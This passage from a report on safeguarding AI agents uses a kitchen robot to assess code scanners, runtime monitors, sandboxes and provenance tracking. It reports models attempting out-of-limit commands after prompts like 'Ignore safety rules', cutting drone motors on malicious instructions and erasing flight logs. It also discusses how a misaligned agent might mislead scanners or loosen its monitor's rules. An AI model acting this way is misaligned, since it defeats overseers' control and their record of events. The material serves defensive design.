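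LRLL's replay of old tasks could also reveal some new harmful combinations if it checked the kitchen's invariants as well as task success. But the replay would cover only tasks the robot had done before.

### Code and instructions that the checks can't follow

A call graph is complete only if the analyzer can determine which function each call will reach. If a skill computes the name of another skill while running and uses it to look that skill up, the analyzer may not be able to determine which skill is called. Gandhi and colleagues report this problem for files and settings whose names a skill computes. They also report that their scanner can't detect code that a skill downloads or assembles as it runs.

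Their scanner does record when part of its analysis is incomplete, instead of treating the absence of findings as a pass. The operator of a self-written library can also reject any skill that the analyzer can't fully resolve. This would exclude some useful code, but the agent can usually rewrite a rejected skill to call functions by fixed names.

Written instructions are harder to restrict, because they make up most of the content in libraries like ASPIRE's. A program analyzer's rules don't apply to a sentence such as "if the counter is full, use any cool surface". In one of Gandhi and colleagues' experiments, code and text rules alone found 146 of 267 risky sets (55%). Adding suggestions from a language model raised this to about 99%, but with more false alarms. Reviewing written instructions is therefore likely to depend on a model's judgment. Gandhi and colleagues didn't test their scanner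 on skills written to mislead it, and a misaligned agent would write both the code and the instructions.

These checks also can't find a kind of harm that nobody has described, such as a robot storing cleaning products next to food. Testing has a slight advantage because a person watching the runs might notice something that no rule mentions, but nobody is likely to watch all 88 runs of 200 skills each.

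## What can be stopped while the skills are running?

A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks actions or states during execution and can block them. A library of 200 skills contains more than a million triples, but the kitchen robot carries out only one sequence of actions on any one evening, and the monitor has to check only that sequence. Its workload depends on how much the robot does.

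A monitor also helps against an agent that doesn't use stored skills. If the monitor checks every call to `turn_on`, it protects the burner equally whether the call comes from `preheat`, a new task program or a skill that another model wrote a year ago. It can also expose harm that nobody noticed in the code, much as slow logins led Andres Freund to the xz-utils backdoor. But the monitor has to assess the call while the robot waits, often using only a camera image.

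### Single actions and recorded state

The simplest monitors check each action by itself. They might limit the arm's speed, the gripper's force or the area where the robot may move. Such a monitor wouldn't prevent the kitchen fire, because every action that leads to it is ordinary. The arm puts a towel down gently inside its permitted area, and later a burner comes on at a normal setting. The monitor could block the burner altogether, but then the robot couldn't cook.

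Other monitors keep a record of the state and check each action against it. If $s$ is the recorded state, $\text{next}(s,a)$ is the state that action $a$ would produce, and $I$ is the set of states that satisfy an invariant, the rule is

$$\text{allow } a \text{ only if } \text{next}(s,a) \in I$$

With the invariant "no flammable object on a burner that is on", the monitor would respond to the three kitchen skills like this:

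| Action | State it would produce | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Save the front left burner as the drop-off spot | Burner off, towel elsewhere | Allow |
| Put the towel at the drop-off spot | Burner off, towel on it | Allow |
| Turn on the front left burner | Burner on, towel on it | Block |

Nobody has to prove anything about the skills for this to work, because the monitor enforces the invariant on whatever code happens to run.

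The record does have to persist from Monday to Tuesday and show correctly where the towel is. If only the robot's actions update the record and a person leaves a towel on the hob, the record won't show it, and the monitor will let the burner come on. A monitor for a shared kitchen therefore needs a camera or some other way to detect what people have moved.

### Speed limits and fences

*ROSClaw* (Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks each command from a language model before a robot receives it. On a small wheeled robot, the software limited speed to 1 metre per second and turning to 1.5 radians per second, and accepted commands only through a short list of channels. The researchers gave four models ten prompts, such as "Ignore safety rules", ten times each. GPT-5.2 attempted something outside the limits in 9% of trials and Llama 4 Maverick in 43%, with the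 other two models in between, and the software blocked every attempt.

That perfect score results largely from how the researchers defined an attempt, since they counted one only when ROSClaw blocked something. If the robot had driven slowly into someone's foot, that would not have counted. Cardenas and colleagues acknowledge that the speed check doesn't prevent collisions, although they offer an optional guard that stops forward motion within 35 centimetres of an obstacle.

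*An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) applies a similar approach to drones. Its software, DroneServer, treats the language model as an untrusted commander and checks each command on a server before it reaches the drone. One check enforces a geofence, a boundary the drone may not cross.

In a test of the geofence, eleven models were asked to fly a simulated drone to a point 50 kilometres away, far outside the boundary. Each model got the order five times on each of two autopilot systems, for 110 trials in all. The model declined in 48 trials and sent the command in the other 62, but the server blocked it each time, so no drone left the permitted zone.

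Every trial used the same order, and the target was far from the boundary, so the result confirms that the fence works in a clear case but is weaker evidence for unusual ones. The researchers also wrote 29 tests, including forged approvals and out-of-range altitudes, and the server handled all of them as specified. They point out that nobody outside the project has tried to break it. The safety checks added little delay, with a median of 0.12 milliseconds per command.

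They found one gap themselves and have since closed it. The function `kill_motors` required confirmation, but one mode of the emergency stop also cut the motors without requiring it. The same mistake would be easy to make in a kitchen, where a burner might respond to both `turn_on` and a timer function, so a monitor should cover every command that can produce heat.

### Checking the scene as well as the command

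Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, tested a monitor that comes closer to what the kitchen needs. It has three checkpoints, called gates. The task gate reviews the user's request, and the action gate reviews each action or skill the planning model proposes. The commit gate pauses a long skill just before the gripper opens or the robot pours something.

At each gate, a small, fast decision model receives the current camera images, a short history and 13 safety rules in plain English. It returns a score between 0 and 1, and LEASH blocks anything that scores too low. One rule is to keep hot surfaces away from combustible materials. A surface known to have been hot recently counts as hot even if it isn't glowing, so the rule covers a burner turned off a minute ago.

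The researchers tested four planning models on 92 simulated tasks with a robot arm, three times each, with and without LEASH. People judged every run and included likely harm as well as actual harm, so carrying a drink over a laptop counted as harmful even if nothing spilled. A safe success usually meant finishing the job without harm, or refusing it if the job itself was dangerous.

| Planning model | Harm rate, without and with LEASH | Safe success, without and with LEASH |
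|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.23%, 0.00% | 78.99%, 80.80% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.48%, 1.45% | 72.10%, 78.62% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.06%, 5.80% | 75.00%, 79.71% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.23%, 12.68% | 23.19%, 51.09% |

Even if the 276 runs were independent, Astra's result of zero harm would be compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 1%. They weren't fully independent, because many tasks were variations on the same scene.

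A bigger difficulty is that the planning models also read the 13 rules, but only when LEASH was on, so some of the improvement comes from telling the models what to avoid. The task gate stopped only about half of the requests that were dangerous from the start, and Astra refused the rest. A misaligned agent might ignore the rules, leaving the operator with only the gates.

The accuracy of the other two gates is hard to interpret for the same reason. With Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol as the planner, more than 99.9% of the actions the gates approved were safe, but these planners rarely proposed a dangerous one. With the weaker GPT-6 Luna as the planner, 25 to 33 unsafe actions got past the action gate, depending on the decision model.

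### What the gates cost, and whether they would save the towel

The overall success rates rose, but Astra succeeded less often with LEASH on the tasks most like the kitchen example, where the robot has to remember something from an earlier request. In one of these tasks, the robot moves a pan that has just been heated, and the user then asks it to put the pan in their hands. Astra caused no harm in any of the 45 runs of this kind, with or without LEASH. In 15 of them it wouldn't handle medication. In the other 30 it succeeded every time without LEASH, but only 22 times with it. So the monitor reduced Astra's successes on these tasks by about a quarter and prevented no harm that the researchers observed.

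A better decision model lessens this drawback. When GPT-6 Luna did the reviewing, Astra succeeded in 25 of the 30 runs. But each review took about 12 seconds, up from about two, and a task can need ten or more reviews.

LEASH might save the towel if `preheat` ran as a separate step, since the action gate would check the camera image of the hob before the burner came on. It could fail if the agent had combined all three skills into `make_dinner`, because the action gate would review that skill before it started, while the towel was still in the gripper. The commit gate would review the release of the towel, but it might reasonably allow this because the hob would still be cold. No check would then run before the burner came on, because the commit gate covers only gripper opening and pouring. An operator could fix this by adding `turn_on` to the commit gate's list.

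Checks on the scene don't replace limits on speed and force either. On a physical arm, Grok 4.7 still caused harm in 5 of 13 runs with LEASH, partly because its movements were unstable. Four other models caused no harm in 13 runs each, but none completed either task that involved moving a blade around or towards a person's hand.

### Isolation

Software can also limit harm at run time by denying each skill the capabilities it doesn't need. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) describes a sandbox in which a skill can use only the resources on a declared list. If `reset_dropoff` can access the saved locations and the camera but not the hob, no change to its code can make it turn on a burner.

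An agent that writes its own skill library shouldn't also write this list. *SkillScope* (2026) also ties the limits to the current task, so a skill may do something only if the task both permits and requires it. A robot that is tidying up would then have no access to the burners, even if its skills can normally use them.

*SkillGuard* (2026) checks permissions every time an agent invokes a skill, but many agents run with much less protection. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Code can isolate skills from files and the network, but the user has to turn this on. Where the software sets no limits, a skill can do anything the user's account can do.

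Isolation works best against a skill that does more than it should. It does little to prevent the kitchen fire, because `put_away_towel` needs to place objects, `preheat` needs the burner, and cooking dinner may require both. When one skill reads files and another sends data, the protection depends largely on whether they share a sandbox. Jiang and colleagues describe designs with one sandbox per skill and designs with one per session. In a shared sandbox, the reader can leave a copy of a file where the sender will find it. Separate sandboxes prevent that, but the agent can still pass one skill's output to the other.

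### Tracking where data came from

Runtime data-flow tracking addresses this gap by attaching labels to data and carrying them along as the data moves. If a program computes a value $y$ from inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, a cautious tracker gives it all their labels:

$$\ell(y) = \ell(x_1) \cup \dots \cup \ell(x_n)$$

The tracker then lets $y$ go to a destination only if that destination may receive data with every label in $\ell(y)$. Anything the care robot reads in the medicine cabinet would have the label "medical". A shopping list computed from that information would have the same label, so the tracker would stop the robot from posting it.

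Language models make this harder because anything in a model's prompt can affect anything it writes. Under the cautious rule, a robot that has looked in the cabinet can't post any list, even one with only bread and tissues. A tracker could instead follow only copied text, but it would miss a list that leaves out grapefruit juice because of a medicine.

Labels can also record how much to trust a value. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, describes several trackers for language-model agents. Fides enforces labels for both secrecy and trustworthiness while the agent runs, and Agent-Sentry tracks whether untrusted sources have influenced the inputs to sensitive functions. This could help in the kitchen if the monitor let the robot put towels only in places that a person had chosen. The saved spot came from `reset_dropoff`, so the monitor would stop the robot before the towel reached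 the hob. However, the robot could no longer conveniently find a free surface by itself.

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) presents ProvenanceGuard, which requires a justification before each tool call. It checks whether the task supports the choice of tool, then whether the values passed to the tool have a proper origin, and finally whether the agent has interpreted its information correctly. It rejects the call at the first stage that lacks enough support. Because a language model makes some of these judgments, the guard can be more flexible than a fixed labeling rule, but it can also be wrong.

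### Missing rules and small steps

Monitors, like the checks on stored code, need somebody to describe the harm. Zhu and colleagues wrote an automatic test for each simulated task, but they couldn't define every hazard in advance, so they also had a person check every run, a safeguard that a household robot lacks.

Broad rules help to some extent. "Keep hot surfaces away from combustible materials" covers towels, cookbooks and oven gloves without listing them, if the model applying the rule recognizes them. An operator can also allow only what is on an approved list, as ROSClaw does with command channels. That protects against unfamiliar commands, but a familiar command can still have an effect nobody thought of.

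Actions that are each within the limits can also add up to harm. In one LEASH task, the user says that grandma must never take more than one sleeping pill a night and has the robot put one in her milk. Later the user asks for another. The second request is much like the first, so the monitor needs a record that the robot has already given her a pill.

A running total handles cases like this. If $c(a_i)$ is how much action $a_i$ uses of some limited quantity, and $B$ is the budget, the monitor blocks any action that would break

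$$\sum_i c(a_i) \le B$$

The total must cover the whole period that matters. LEASH's gates receive only the last five actions, although the task gate also receives earlier requests. A counter needs almost no memory and could run for months, but someone has to choose what it counts. For example, a limit on pills would not stop a heater from coming on for five minutes, fifty times a day.

### Wrong readings and permanent effects

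A state monitor needs accurate information to work well. Li and colleagues' survey of robot programs reports a test of thirteen systems that use vision-language models to detect failed robot actions. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5. LEASH's task gate made the right decision about 81% of the time in simulation and, with Astra as the planner, 11 times out of 15 on the physical robot. Fifteen decisions are too few to measure the difference, but Zhu and colleagues suspect that poorer camera images reduced accuracy on the physical robot.

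Simple instruments can also mislead a monitor. Ramos Silva and Burke set DroneServer to bring a drone home when its battery fell to 0.25 of capacity. The documentation said the battery reading was a fraction, but one autopilot reported 77% as 77.0. The rule would never have taken effect, because the reading wouldn't have fallen to 0.25 in normal use. They found and corrected the mismatch. Reading the rule alone wouldn't have revealed it, so an operator should trigger each rule deliberately before relying on it.

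When its information is missing or out of date, a monitor can fall back on a safe default. DroneServer then rejects commands to take off or fly somewhere new, but still allows the drone to land, hold its position or return. It also blocks a command if the checking software fails. A kitchen monitor with a blocked camera could likewise stop the robot from turning burners on but always let it turn them off. Freezing would be a poor default for a robot holding a pan over a flame.

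Some effects are permanent, so actions that cause them have to be checked before they run. LEASH has a commit gate for this reason, and DroneServer asks for confirmation before dangerous commands such as cutting the motors. The confirmation protects mainly against mistakes. When a simulated mission contained malicious instructions, some models completed the confirmation and cut the motors anyway. The fixed limits on altitude, speed and area held in every case. Ramos Silva and Burke suggest requiring a second approval through a separate channel, which they haven't built yet.

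### Keeping the monitor out of the agent's reach

A monitor offers little protection if the agent can change the monitor's code or settings. In one DroneServer trial, GLM-4.7-Flash was flying a simulated drone to a hospital when it drew and enabled a geofence around the destination. The system then blocked every command that would have brought the drone home. The model seems to have made the fence too strict by accident, but a misaligned agent with the same access could make one too loose.

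The obvious precaution is to store the monitor and its rules outside the skill library, somewhere the agent can't write. ROSClaw blocked changes to the robot's settings in its experiments. DroneServer adds its own fence to the one in the drone's autopilot, because a single setting can disable the autopilot's fence without warning. *ClawKeeper* (2026) puts the safety checks in a separate agent, called a Watcher, which can run on a different machine from the agent it supervises. The monitor also needs its own way to detect a towel, rather than relying on a flammability check from the skill library.

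The monitor's log needs the same protection. DroneServer's malicious mission also included an instruction to wipe the flight logs, and in individual trials a model did erase them. The server keeps a separate record of every decision, including the commands it blocks. A blocked command can be the most useful entry for a reviewer. If the kitchen monitor blocks a command to turn on the front left burner because of a towel, the earlier entries will show that `put_away_towel` left the towel there and that `reset_dropoff` had chosen the spot. The reviewer then knows to read those two functions together with the one that issued the command.
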